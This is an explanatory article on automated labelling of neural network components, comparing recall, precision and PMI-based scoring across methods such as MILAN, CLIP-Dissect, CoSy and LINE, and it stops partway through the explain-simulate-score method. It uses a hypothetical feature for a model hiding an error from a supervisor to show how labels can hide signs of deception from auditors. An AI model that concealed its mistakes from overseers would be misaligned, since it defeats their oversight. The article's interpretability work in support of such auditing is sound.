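# Distinctive and typical explanations of what a model component does

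## What an explanation of a component can report

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple numerical operations. Training sets the numbers in it, so nobody decides in advance what any particular part will do, and the people who build a language model or an image classifier usually cannot tell how it arrives at an output. Interpretability researchers try to find out by looking inside the network. They often write short descriptions of single parts, for instance that one neuron responds to pictures of dogs and another to legal English. Such a description can report what the part does most of the time or what distinguishes it from something else. These two aims often lead to different descriptions of the same part, and the choice between them can determine whether a search for dangerous behaviour in a model succeeds.

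### Components, activations and labels

A component is any part of a model that researchers explain as a unit. The simplest is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on a single number. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Researchers can extract further components, called features, by a method described below. A component's activation is the number it outputs on a given input, and it "fires" on that input when its activation exceeds a threshold.

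What counts as a component firing is partly a matter of choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything that turns an input into one number. This includes features but excludes attention heads, which output a whole list of numbers, so anyone who wants to label a head must first decide what counts as its firing. Researchers also choose the threshold above which a unit counts as firing. For features it is normally zero, since a feature outputs exactly zero on most inputs. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which labels neurons in image networks, sets the threshold so high that only about the top 1% of a neuron's activations count. Language models compute an activation at every token (a word or a piece of one), so the simplest way to count whole passages is to take the highest activation in each.

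A label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what a component responds to or does. It is based on the exemplar set, which is the set of inputs on which the component fires. That set is usually far too large to read, so the labeller sees a small sample, in most cases the inputs with the strongest activations. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* uses 15 images per neuron. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, illustrate each feature with examples from its top 20 texts. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a component corresponds to the set of inputs that activate it, and a concept to the set of inputs it applies to. Interpreting a component then means aligning concept sets with the component's set, and one can measure their overlap.

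Neurons are often hard to explain because many of them fire in several unrelated contexts. A common explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network designed to undo the overlap. It converts the model's activations at one point into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the nonzero entries. Each entry is a feature, and the collection of features is a dictionary. Every feature has a fixed pattern, and the reconstruction is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalizes feature activation, so few features fire at once. A variant called Top-K drops the penalty and keeps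 only the k largest entries.

Templeton and colleagues trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. The dictionaries did not capture the rest, up to 35%, so a search through labelled features cannot find it.

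A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have 34 million features, too many for people to read by hand. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which a language model receives a feature's strongest examples and writes a few words about them. Auditors, the people or AI agents who examine a model for hidden or dangerous behaviour, then work from these labelled features. Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Templeton and colleagues report features for deception, power-seeking and security holes in code, but they warn against inferring much from their existence, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

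### Two goals and three labels

Typicality is how much of a component's activity a description covers. Distinctiveness is how well the description separates that activity from a stated comparison. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that a component of a language model fires on 1,000 of the 100,000 passages in a collection, and that a labeller is choosing among three descriptions.

| Label | Passages it fits | Firing passages it fits | Recall | Precision | PMI (bits) |
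|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "everyday prose" | 90,000 | 900 | 90% | 1% | 0 |
| B: "medical text" | 5,000 | 600 | 60% | 12% | 3.58 |
| C: "hiding an error from a supervisor" | 20 | 10 | 1% | 50% | 5.64 |

All three are true of something the component does, and they overlap: at least 500 of the firing passages fit both A and B.

A label's recall is the share of firing inputs that match it. Label A matches 900 of the 1,000 passages on which the component fires, so its recall is 90%. A label's precision is the share of matching inputs on which the component fires. Label A matches 90,000 passages and the component fires on 900 of them, so its precision is 1%. Recall measures typicality, and precision measures distinctiveness when the comparison is with other inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines the two terms this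 way, but usage varies. Templeton and colleagues call recall "specificity" and precision "sensitivity". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some papers swap precision and recall, because they treat the component as a classifier for the concept instead of treating the label as a prediction about the component.

Neither recall nor precision is enough alone. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat. The correct label is "pet", but "animal", which is too broad, also has perfect recall, and "dog", which is too narrow, also has perfect precision. They then ran the same check on real components in vision and language models, starting from a correct label for each. When they added random inputs to the set the label was said to fit, roughly doubling it, recall did not fall for any component.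 When they instead removed about half of the inputs from that set, precision fell noticeably for only 46% of components.

Overly broad labels are a common problem in practice. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a component that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "all uses of 'stop'" scores highly for this component under a method that depends mostly on recall. The paper predicts that this problem will worsen as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a complete failure of precision. Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature labels, described one feature as web development instructions, but texts generated from that description did not activate the feature at all. The feature responded to a much narrower subject, the programming language Dart.

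Label A is broad, but its worse defect is that knowing that a passage is everyday prose gives no information about whether the component will fire on it. The component fires on 1% of everyday prose, the same rate as on all passages. Label A would have the same 90% recall if the component fired at random.

### From recall to precision in one formula

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It measures how much more often a description d applies to the exemplar set E than it applies in general:

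PMI = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

Here p(d|E) is the share of firing inputs that d fits, and p(d) is the share of all inputs that d fits. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio p(d|E)/p(d), measured in bits, so each extra bit means the ratio has doubled. "Everyday prose" fits 90% of firing passages and 90% of all passages, which gives a ratio of 1, or 0 bits. "Medical text" fits 60% of firing passages and 5% of all passages, which gives a ratio of 12, or 3.58 bits. "Hiding an error from a supervisor" fits only 1% of firing passages but 0.02% of all passages, which gives a ratio of 50, or 5.64 bits.

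For a single component, PMI produces the same ranking as precision. To see why, write n(d) for the number of inputs that the label fits, n(E) for the number on which the component fires, n(d,E) for the number where both hold, and N for the total. Then p(d|E) is n(d,E)/n(E), which is the definition of recall, so a labeller who ranks descriptions by p(d|E) is ranking them by recall. Dividing by p(d), which is n(d)/N, gives

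p(d|E) / p(d) = [n(d,E) / n(d)] × [N / n(E)] = precision / p(E)

where p(E) is the share of all inputs on which the component fires. Taking logarithms,

PMI = log precision − log p(E)

The last term is the same for every label of the component, so it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. In the example, p(E) is 1%, and label C scores log 0.5 − log 0.01 = −1 + 6.64 = 5.64 bits, as shown in the table.

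The equivalence holds only within one component. If a component fires on half of all inputs, no label's PMI with it can exceed 1 bit, even at perfect precision. If it fires on one input in ten thousand, the maximum is 13.3 bits. Sorting many components by the PMI of their best labels will tend to put the rarely firing ones at the top, partly because their maximum is higher.

Many labelling methods use a compromise. They multiply the penalty for common descriptions by a weight, λ, usually between 0 and 1:

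score = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

The same counts show what the weight does. Since p(d) equals recall × p(E) / precision, substituting for it gives

score = (1 − λ) log recall + λ log precision − λ log p(E)

Again the last term is the same for every label. At λ = 0 the labeller ranks by recall alone, and at λ = 1 by precision alone. In between, λ sets the exchange rate. The scores of the three labels, in bits, are straight lines in λ:

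- A: −0.15 + 0.15λ
- B: −0.74 + 4.32λ
- C: −6.64 + 12.29λ

Label A scores highest when λ is below 0.14, label B from there to 0.74, and label C above 0.74. The same component, on the same data, is therefore labeled an everyday-prose component, a medical component or a concealment component depending on the chosen value of λ. Oikarinen and colleagues found that weighted PMI passes their tests for labels that are too broad or too narrow under some settings and fails them under others. This is to be expected, because changing λ moves the score between recall and precision.

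In this identity, p(d|E) is the share of firing inputs that d fits. Published labelling methods, such as *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), instead estimate this probability with a model. For those methods, the formula indicates the direction of λ's effect but does not determine the crossing points.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is among the measures that pass the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. Of the three labels, B scores 0.20, while A and C each score about 0.02. This ranking is sensible for choosing the single label that best predicts the component. But the concealment label scores no better than "everyday prose", so a labeller who keeps only the top-scoring label will discard both.

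PMI has the opposite weakness. Its maximum for this component is 6.64 bits, and a label can reach that by fitting only one passage in the collection, provided the component fires on it. A description detailed enough to match only that passage would score higher than all three candidates. Even label C is based on only 20 passages.

### What the labeller gets to see

Calculating these figures would require checking all 100,000 passages against every label, which nobody has done. The small exemplar sample used instead distorts the two measures in different ways.

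The first issue is recall. A labeller who reads 20 firing passages picked at random has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one that involves hiding an error, so most labellers would never think of C. If the labeller reads the 20 strongest activations instead, the result depends on where the concealment passages rank. If all ten are at the top, they fill half the sample, fifty times their share of the component's firings, and the labeller may well mistake a rare behaviour for the main one. Templeton and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect in a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and tourist attractions. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects on similar grounds to the common practice of asking raters whether a label suits the strongest examples, because their answers measure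 only recall and leave out the weaker activations.

Precision is harder to measure, because the firing inputs contain no evidence about it. Measuring it requires collecting inputs that match the label and checking whether the component fires on them. When the label is narrow, a random sample of text will seldom include such inputs. Only one passage in 5,000 fits label C, for example. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on "2000" but is labeled as firing on both "2000" and "2001". The label is wrong half the time, but a test with five top examples and five random ones can easily give it a perfect score, because "2001" hardly ever appears in five random texts. They propose generating test sentences from the label instead, though Templeton and colleagues found it hard to generate text about a concept without bias.

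### What an auditor would conclude

An auditor looking for signs that a model conceals its mistakes might read one label per component. If the label is "everyday prose", the auditor would move on. The label "medical text" is much better supported, since medical text is twelve times as common among the firing passages as in the whole collection and accounts for most of them, but the auditor would still move on. Both labels are accurate, but the auditor couldn't learn about the concealment from either one, or even tell that something was missing.

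With label C the auditor rightly stops, but can easily go wrong afterwards. The label describes only 1% of the component's activity, and the other 990 firings have nothing to do with hiding an error from a supervisor. If the auditor uses the component as an alarm for concealment, it goes off 1,000 times over the 100,000 passages, is right 10 times, and misses 10 of the 20 real cases. The label's precision of 50% is the alarm's detection rate, and the label's recall of 1% is the share of alarms that are correct. Oikarinen and colleagues warn about this exchange of terms. If the auditor instead switches the component off to remove the behaviour, that changes what the model does on 600 medical passages, and the component was silent in half the concealment cases anyway.

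The counts also do not distinguish between kinds of passages among the ten. Label C fits a news story about a nurse who covers up a dosing mistake as well as it fits a transcript in which the model covers up a mistake of its own.

### Distinctive compared with what

So far the comparison has been with the other passages in the collection. The auditor can choose a different comparison, which can change a label's PMI even though the component stays the same. Suppose the auditor cares only about a hospital deployment and counts only the 5,000 medical passages, 600 of which make the component fire. "Medical text" now fits all 5,000 passages, whether or not the component fires on them, so its PMI drops from 3.58 bits to 0. If all 20 of label C's passages are medical, its PMI drops from 5.64 bits to 2.06.

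What the comparison is made against is the reference class, and until someone names one the word "distinctive" has no meaning. Four kinds matter for explaining components:

- Other inputs: a feature that Templeton and colleagues examined fires on a misspelled variable name in computer code but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.
- Other components: McCann counted 101 features with the label "plural nouns", so the label cannot tell any of them from the rest.
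- Other outputs: a component may push a model towards "are" instead of "is" (the rejected alternative is called a foil) and do nothing to favour "are" over "were".
- Other models: a feature may fire in a model after further training and have no counterpart before it, the kind of change that researchers look for in "model diffing", for which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers SAEs particularly effective.

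A description can be distinctive in one of these senses but not in another. "Medical text" separates the passages the component fires on from ordinary ones quite well, but it does little to identify the component if three hundred others also fire on medical text. If the same component in an earlier version of the model fired on all of these passages except the ten that involve hiding an error, a comparison of the two versions would return only those ten and omit the medical text. That result would be right for an auditor who wants to know what the latest round of training did, but it would badly mislead one who wants to know what the component is for.

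The PMI formula can make different comparisons depending on how p(d) is defined. In the worked example, p(d) is the share of all passages that the description fits, so PMI penalises descriptions that suit many inputs. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* writes the formula exactly as above, but its p(d) is the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron, so its PMI penalises descriptions that suit many neurons. A description can easily do well on one version and badly on the other.

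## Image-model neurons labelled by mutual information

Automatic labelling of neurons began with image models. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, used images in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts. It gave each neuron the concept whose labelled regions best overlapped the regions where the neuron fired, so it could not name anything outside its list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* removed that limit in 2022 with MILAN, a method that writes free-text labels and scores them by PMI. CLIP-Dissect, from the same year, uses the same formula with a different reference class and a much heavier penalty on common descriptions. Newer methods have since overtaken both, but these two still show most clearly how the formula affects labels in practice.

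### How MILAN writes a label

A neuron in a convolutional image network applies the same calculation at every position in an image, so its output is a map of how strongly it responds at each position. In each of the 15 images in a neuron's exemplar set E, MILAN uses this map to highlight the regions where the neuron's activation is above its firing threshold, which is the 99th percentile of its activations.

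MILAN estimates the formula's two probabilities, p(d|E) and p(d), with models trained on human descriptions. No suitable descriptions existed, so the researchers collected them. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks, showed each neuron's exemplar set to three people, and asked each person to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions. They then trained a captioning network to predict those sentences from the images, which gives p(d|E), and a small language model on the sentences alone, which gives p(d).

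MILAN's p(d) reflects how common a description is among the neurons of the seven networks, not among photographs. This is true whichever network MILAN is labelling.

Ranking descriptions by PMI alone tends to produce broken English. The paper attributes this to the p(d) term, which discourages common function words such as "the". A sentence's PMI is a sum over its words, and each word contributes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is with the images than without them. "The" is about equally likely either way, so it adds almost nothing. A rare noun that the images make much more likely adds several bits, so the best-scoring description is a string of content words.

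MILAN has two safeguards against this. It first runs a beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps the 50 most probable candidates at each step, judged by p(d|E) alone. It then reranks the 50 finished sentences by the weighted score with λ = 0.2, which, by the exchange rate worked out earlier, gives recall four times the weight of precision. The beam search also favours typical descriptions, because one that suits only one or two of the 15 images will seldom be among the 50 most probable, and reranking cannot recover what the search has dropped. So despite its name and formula, MILAN mostly reports what is typical, with a mild correction towards what is distinctive.

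### What the correction gained

The researchers compared MILAN's labels with the human descriptions on four networks, leaving the tested network out of the training data each time. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares two texts using the vectors a language model assigns to their words. "Captioning alone" in the table is MILAN without the p(d) term. ImageNet contains photographs of objects, and Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

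| Network and its training images | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN | Gain from p(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .24 | .34 | .38 | .04 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .21 | .31 | .37 | .06 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .25 | .27 | .35 | .08 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .22 | .30 | .31 | .01 |

The paper uses these results to justify PMI. The gain is worthwhile on the first three networks, but on the last it is 0.01, which is too small to support any conclusion by itself.

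It is also unclear how much this test can reveal about distinctiveness. The annotators described one neuron's images at a time, and their instructions asked what the images show, not what sets them apart from another neuron's images, so their descriptions report what is typical. The annotators also agreed rather poorly with one another. Their descriptions of the same neuron score between .17 and .27, depending on the network, and on all four networks in the table MILAN agrees with people better than people agree among themselves. One possible reason is that MILAN uses short stock phrases, which have a good chance of resembling somebody's description. Its labels average 2.7 words against the annotators' 4.5 and draw on a vocabulary of about 1,000 words against 4,600.

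### An audit for faces and a repair

The paper takes the view that a labelling method must be tested in use, and it reports an audit. Another group had blurred all the faces in ImageNet to keep information about individuals out of trained models, and had released the blurred version along with classifiers trained on it. The audit tested whether 12 such classifiers had nevertheless developed neurons that respond to faces. The researchers used MILAN to label a selection of neurons in each classifier and the same neurons in counterparts trained on ordinary ImageNet, with only unblurred pictures as exemplars. They then searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth" and inspected every hit by hand.

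They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred faces, so blurring reduced the number by only a third. Several of the 142 appeared to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

The positive finding is solid because people checked the neurons the search found, but nobody checked the ones it passed over. If a neuron's 15 images showed mostly dogs and a few faces, it would probably get a dog label and the search would miss it, so both counts are best read as minimums. An auditor who ran the same search and found nothing could not conclude that a model has no face neurons.

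The p(d) term also makes this kind of search harder. If faces are a common subject among neurons, the language model assigns "faces" a high probability, which lowers that label's score for every face neuron. The effect is slight at λ = 0.2. A stronger penalty could replace "faces" with something rarer, such as a kind of hat, and a keyword search for "faces" would miss the neuron. Recall is the better objective for counting the neurons that respond to one known thing.

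In the second application, the researchers used MILAN's labels to repair a classifier. They trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each, and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the images. In the test images, the corner held a random class name, usually a wrong one. The classifier got 58.8% of these right, against 69.9% of images without misleading text. MILAN gave 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined a label containing "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed each of the 300 in turn to measure how much accuracy fell on images without misleading text, and then deleted them in order, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least.

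Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a little under half of the drop the text had caused. This result relied on using misleading images to decide when to stop deleting neurons. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points. The same procedure gained less than one point when applied to all neurons regardless of label, so the labels did help. But they would not have been enough alone, because they only narrowed the candidates to 300, and the removal test picked the 13.

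### Where the labels fail

One neuron in the paper fires on dog faces and on cupcakes, but MILAN's label leaves out the cupcakes. Other labels are vague or wrong. MILAN labelled a neuron "similar color patterns" where a person wrote "sea life", and it gave "noodle dishes" to one that responds to brass instruments among other things. A neuron that responds to the crowd at a sports event got "athletes", which describes the surroundings of the highlighted region. In *MAMI*, Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024) changed how the captioning network weighs its images and show a further case, in which MILAN's "roofs and roofs" became "pizza and roofs". Overall, their change raised BERTScore on pooled data only slightly, from .473 to .481.

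The cupcake case is the most worrying for an auditor because the label is true and fluent, and nothing in it indicates that the neuron has a second subject. Raising λ would not fix this. It could make the label name the rarer subject, but the label would then omit the other. A neuron with two subjects needs a description that lists both, and neither recall nor precision guarantees one.

### CLIP-Dissect and its four similarity functions

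CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. Oikarinen and Weng used it to label neurons without collecting any human descriptions. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a set of probing images and a list of candidate concepts, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and compute CLIP's similarity between every image and every concept. The result is the concept-activation matrix, with one row per image and one column per concept.
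2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each, averaged over positions.
3. Compare this list of activations with each column of the matrix, and label the neuron with the concept whose column is most similar.

The choice of label depends largely on what "similar" means in the last step, and Oikarinen and Weng tried four definitions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists, so it gives a lot of weight to the many images on which the neuron barely responds. Rank reorder rearranges the neuron's activations to match the images' ranking for the concept and measures how much that changes the list.

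The third definition, WPMI, is the weighted PMI score with λ = 0.6. Its exemplar set B is the 28 images that activate the neuron most strongly. CLIP classifies each image over the whole concept list, which gives a probability for each concept t, and p(t|B) is the product of t's probabilities across the 28 images. The fourth definition, SoftWPMI, sets λ to 1 and uses the top 100 images. It gives each image a probability of belonging to the exemplar set, from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth.

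WPMI takes a product over the images, so a concept has to suit every one of them. If CLIP gives the concept a probability of one in a million on a single image, that image lowers the concept's score by 20 bits. In SoftWPMI, the hundredth image contributes the factor 1 − 0.97 × (1 − p), where p is CLIP's probability for the concept. This factor cannot fall below 0.03, so the same mismatch lowers the score by only about 5 bits. On the strongest image, it would lower the score by about 9 bits. SoftWPMI therefore penalizes mismatches less than WPMI does, especially on the weaker images.

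To get p(t), both versions average the probability of the concept over the exemplar sets of all the neurons in the layer under study. So MILAN and CLIP-Dissect both compare a neuron with other neurons, but not with the same ones:

| Method | Images per neuron | λ | What the general probability is averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 15 | 0.2 | Human descriptions of neurons in seven image networks |
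| CLIP-Dissect, WPMI | 28 | 0.6 | Neurons in the same layer |
| CLIP-Dissect, SoftWPMI | 100 | 1 | Neurons in the same layer |

The last column can determine the label. Suppose that a layer has 2,048 neurons, of which 200 fire on dogs in general and five on terriers. Then p("dog") is roughly 0.1 and p("terrier") roughly 0.0024, so at λ = 1 the second term of the score adds 3.4 bits for "dog" and 8.7 bits for "terrier". If a neuron's images suit "dog" almost perfectly, for a first term of −0.1 bits, and "terrier" less well, for −4 bits, the neuron is labelled "terrier", by 4.7 bits to 3.3. If only 20 of the layer's neurons fired on dogs in general and five still fired on terriers, the same neuron would be labelled "dog", by 6.6 bits to 4.7. The label "terrier" therefore doesn't mean that the neuron ignores other dogs.

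Oikarinen and Weng compared the four functions on the final layer of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Each neuron in that layer stands for one class, so the right label is known. They repeated the test with four sets of probing images. The candidate labels were the 1,000 class names for the exact-label columns and the 20,000 common words for the last column.

| Similarity function | Exact label, ImageNet images | Exact label, average of four image sets | Similarity to the class name, average |
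|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 10.4% | .258 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 68.4% | .426 |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 61.2% | .448 |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 76.8% | .453 |

SoftWPMI performed best, and Oikarinen and Weng used it for the rest of their work. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the penalty on common concepts, because none of the four methods is WPMI with the penalty removed, and rank reorder, which has no such penalty, found the exact label more often than WPMI did. Oikarinen and Weng had also chosen WPMI's settings because they worked best on final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, the kind used in the test.

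The final layer also suits comparison between neighbouring neurons unusually well, because each of its thousand neurons represents a different class. Whatever distinguishes a neuron from its neighbours is therefore also its function, which isn't guaranteed in hidden layers.

On this final layer, MILAN's labels were much further from the class names, with a similarity of .28 against .53 for CLIP-Dissect. Neurons in hidden layers have no correct labels to compare against, so Oikarinen and Weng judged those labels by eye against each neuron's five strongest images. They found MILAN's labels sometimes very accurate but often too generic or plainly wrong. One version of MILAN labelled a neuron for buses "vehicles". A λ of 0.2 should produce more generic labels than a λ of 1, but the two methods differ in so many other ways that λ can't account for the whole difference.

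CLIP-Dissect's labels tend to be too specific. It gave "zebra" to an early neuron that probably just detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. The labels also mainly describe a neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from further down the activation range and found that the labels matched images in the top 0.1% quite well but were often only loosely related to those from the top 1% and 5%.

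Since the score is relative, a concept can score highest without fitting any image. Oikarinen and Weng probed ResNet-50 with a set of pictures that contained no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still gave 46 of 118 dog neurons the right breed and 22 of 59 bird neurons the right species. The recall of these correct labels is zero on those pictures, because none of the pictures that make the neurons fire match them. This could help an auditor whose test data lack the dangerous case. But more than half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, and no one could have told which from the pictures alone.

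### Testing labels with generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed a test that starts from the label instead of the images that activate the neuron most strongly. An image generator draws pictures of whatever the label describes, the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and two scores compare the neuron's activations on the two sets. The first, AUC, is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a random control picture, so 0.5 means the label is no better than a guess. The second, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the two average activations, in standard deviations of the control activations. On final-layer neurons, the true class names had an AUC of at least 0.98, while randomly chosen names had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49.

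Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on six networks, using 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each. MILAN's AUC ranged from .44 to .65, close to guessing. CLIP-Dissect's ranged from .78 to .95 and INVERT's from .73 to .96, but INVERT selects its labels by AUC, which Kopf and colleagues say may favour it. CLIP-Dissect scored highest on the mean activation difference for five of the six networks.

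MILAN scored poorly partly because an image generator can't draw some of its labels well, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". CoSy also suits CLIP-Dissect's objective better than MILAN's. It measures precision, meaning whether a neuron fires on inputs that match its label, but not how much of the neuron's activity the label covers. A label that fits 1% of a neuron's firings could get a perfect score. The ranking is therefore good evidence that MILAN's labels predict activation poorly, but no evidence that CLIP-Dissect's labels are complete.

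### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Many later methods replaced MILAN's purpose-built captioning network with large general models. *Beyond Top Activations* lists several, including Describe-and-Dissect, which uses pretrained language models to describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and MAIA, an agent that can also generate and edit images to test its guesses. Linear Explanations writes a label as a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Describing the dog-and-cupcake neuron requires this kind of label.

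*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the generated-image test to search for concepts that activate a neuron. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model then proposes another concept based on the scores so far, and the process runs for ten rounds. On CoSy's test, LINE reached an average AUC of .95, compared with .84 for CLIP-Dissect, .82 for INVERT and .76 for Describe-and-Dissect.

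LINE searches with generated images, so we would expect it to have an advantage on a test that also uses them. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that CoSy may favour specific concepts and that neither of its scores passes all the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. So they also measured, on real images, how well each label tracks the neuron's whole range of activation. LINE came first on this test too, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect was smaller.

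They make the opposite complaint about MILAN, that it has difficulty capturing broad concepts and produces descriptions that are too narrow. This is an opinion, since they did not include MILAN in their experiments. It need not contradict Oikarinen and Weng, because a label can be too narrow for a neuron that responds to two subjects and too vague for a neuron that responds to one.

To avoid narrow labels, LINE ends with a round in which the language model generalises from the three best concepts. For one neuron, the search had moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and in the last round the model proposed "table-based exercise". Zaigrajew and colleagues think this phrase captures the neuron's broader subject, but it scored lower than "weightlifting", which remained the label. In longer runs of 20 rounds, the general description scored highest for only about 4% of neurons. A score based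 on average activation will usually be higher for the narrower phrase.

Researchers now also use low activations as evidence of what a neuron does. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, using networks trained to predict each neuron's response. From 1.2 million photographs, they took the 15 that drove a neuron most and the 15 that drove it least, and had a language model describe both sets. In the visual area V4, the networks predicted that images generated from descriptions of the top 15 would drive 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. However, because the two sets come from opposite extremes, they can differ in many ways at once.

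Images that nearly activate a neuron are more informative, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses them for its comparison. It pairs each strongly activating image with the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those on which the neuron's activation is below its average. The reference class is still other inputs, but only ones that closely resemble the strongly activating images.

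In the first experiment, a model that handles both images and text wrote three labels for each of 200 sparse-autoencoder features, both with and without the contrasting images. Of the 600 labels in each condition, 529 were different with the contrasting images and 390 without them. The labels written with contrasting images also tracked the features' activations better for all but one of the models tested.

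Their second step chooses among candidate labels. It takes CLIP's vector for each strong image and subtracts the part that lies along the vector of the image's contrasting partner. It then averages the results and picks the label whose text vector is closest to that average. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the shared part to subtract, much as λ sets the penalty in weighted PMI. Pictures generated from the chosen labels activated the neurons about 6% more than pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels, averaged over four sets of components.

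One of their examples shows how a typical label can mislead. Nearly all the strongest images of one feature contain a spider, and the other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but generated pictures of spiders hardly activated it. One of the strongest images shows a web with no spider, and the contrasting images contained insects and spiders but no webs. The contrastive method chose "spider web", and pictures of webs activated the feature strongly.

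Too much contrast can also produce a wrong label. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. When the method subtracted everything elephants have in common with other animals, it returned "elephant tree", which is a plant. At γ = 0.5 it returned "African elephant".

The same thing happened on a larger scale with a model for detecting skin cancer. Images of skin lesions look so alike that the two sets had an average similarity of .96, and full subtraction removed much of the useful signal. With only the diagnostic classes as candidate labels, the correlation between label and activation fell to 12%, against 21% for CLIP-Dissect. Half-strength subtraction, with candidate labels written from the contrasts, did best, at 25%. On ordinary photographs, Linear Explanations, which fits the whole range of activation, beat the contrastive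 method on this measure. That would make sense if contrast makes labels fit the highest activations better and the rest less well. Bouanani and colleagues interpret the result similarly.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much each kind of evidence helps predict a feature's activation. They selected 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features and, for each, five pairs of images that the network represents similarly but that activate the feature very differently. A language model then had to pick the image in each pair that activates the feature more, so guessing would score 50%. For features of the image model DINOv3 on bird photographs, the language model scored 62.8% when given a text label written from the images that activate the feature most. It scored 66.3% when given those images themselves, and 73.0% when also given images with low activation.

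On ImageNet the same three figures were 74.1%, 74.7% and 76.9%, so the contrast helped much less. ImageNet's categories are broad, so knowing a feature's general subject is often enough to choose the right image. When every image shows a bird, a label that says only "bird" is nearly useless. Searches for dangerous behaviour are probably more like the bird case, since the harmful version of an action can look much like the harmless one.

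Even matched images do not separate some properties. One feature's strong and weak examples suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but they were almost as consistent with the bird's pose or with its being in flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature inside the network and converted the altered activations back into a picture, the tail turned whiter. Adding such pictures to the strong and weak examples improved predictions in seven of eight settings, by up to 1.8 points.

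## Language-model neurons labelled from their strongest activations

To label a component of a language model, researchers usually have a language model summarise the examples that activate it most strongly. This method is simpler than MILAN's or CLIP-Dissect's. It does not penalise common descriptions, so a label distinguishes the component from others only if the examples or a later test ensure that it does. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Researchers now apply variants with the same biases to millions of sparse-autoencoder features.

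### Explain, simulate, score

The method has three steps. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reran it with OpenAI's code and give the details:

1. Explain. Run GPT-2 on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from its training data. Find the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations and show them to GPT-4, with the activation written beside each token. GPT-4 writes a short label.
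2. Simulate. Give GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts, without the real activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token.
3. Score. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a label that doesn't help scores about 0.

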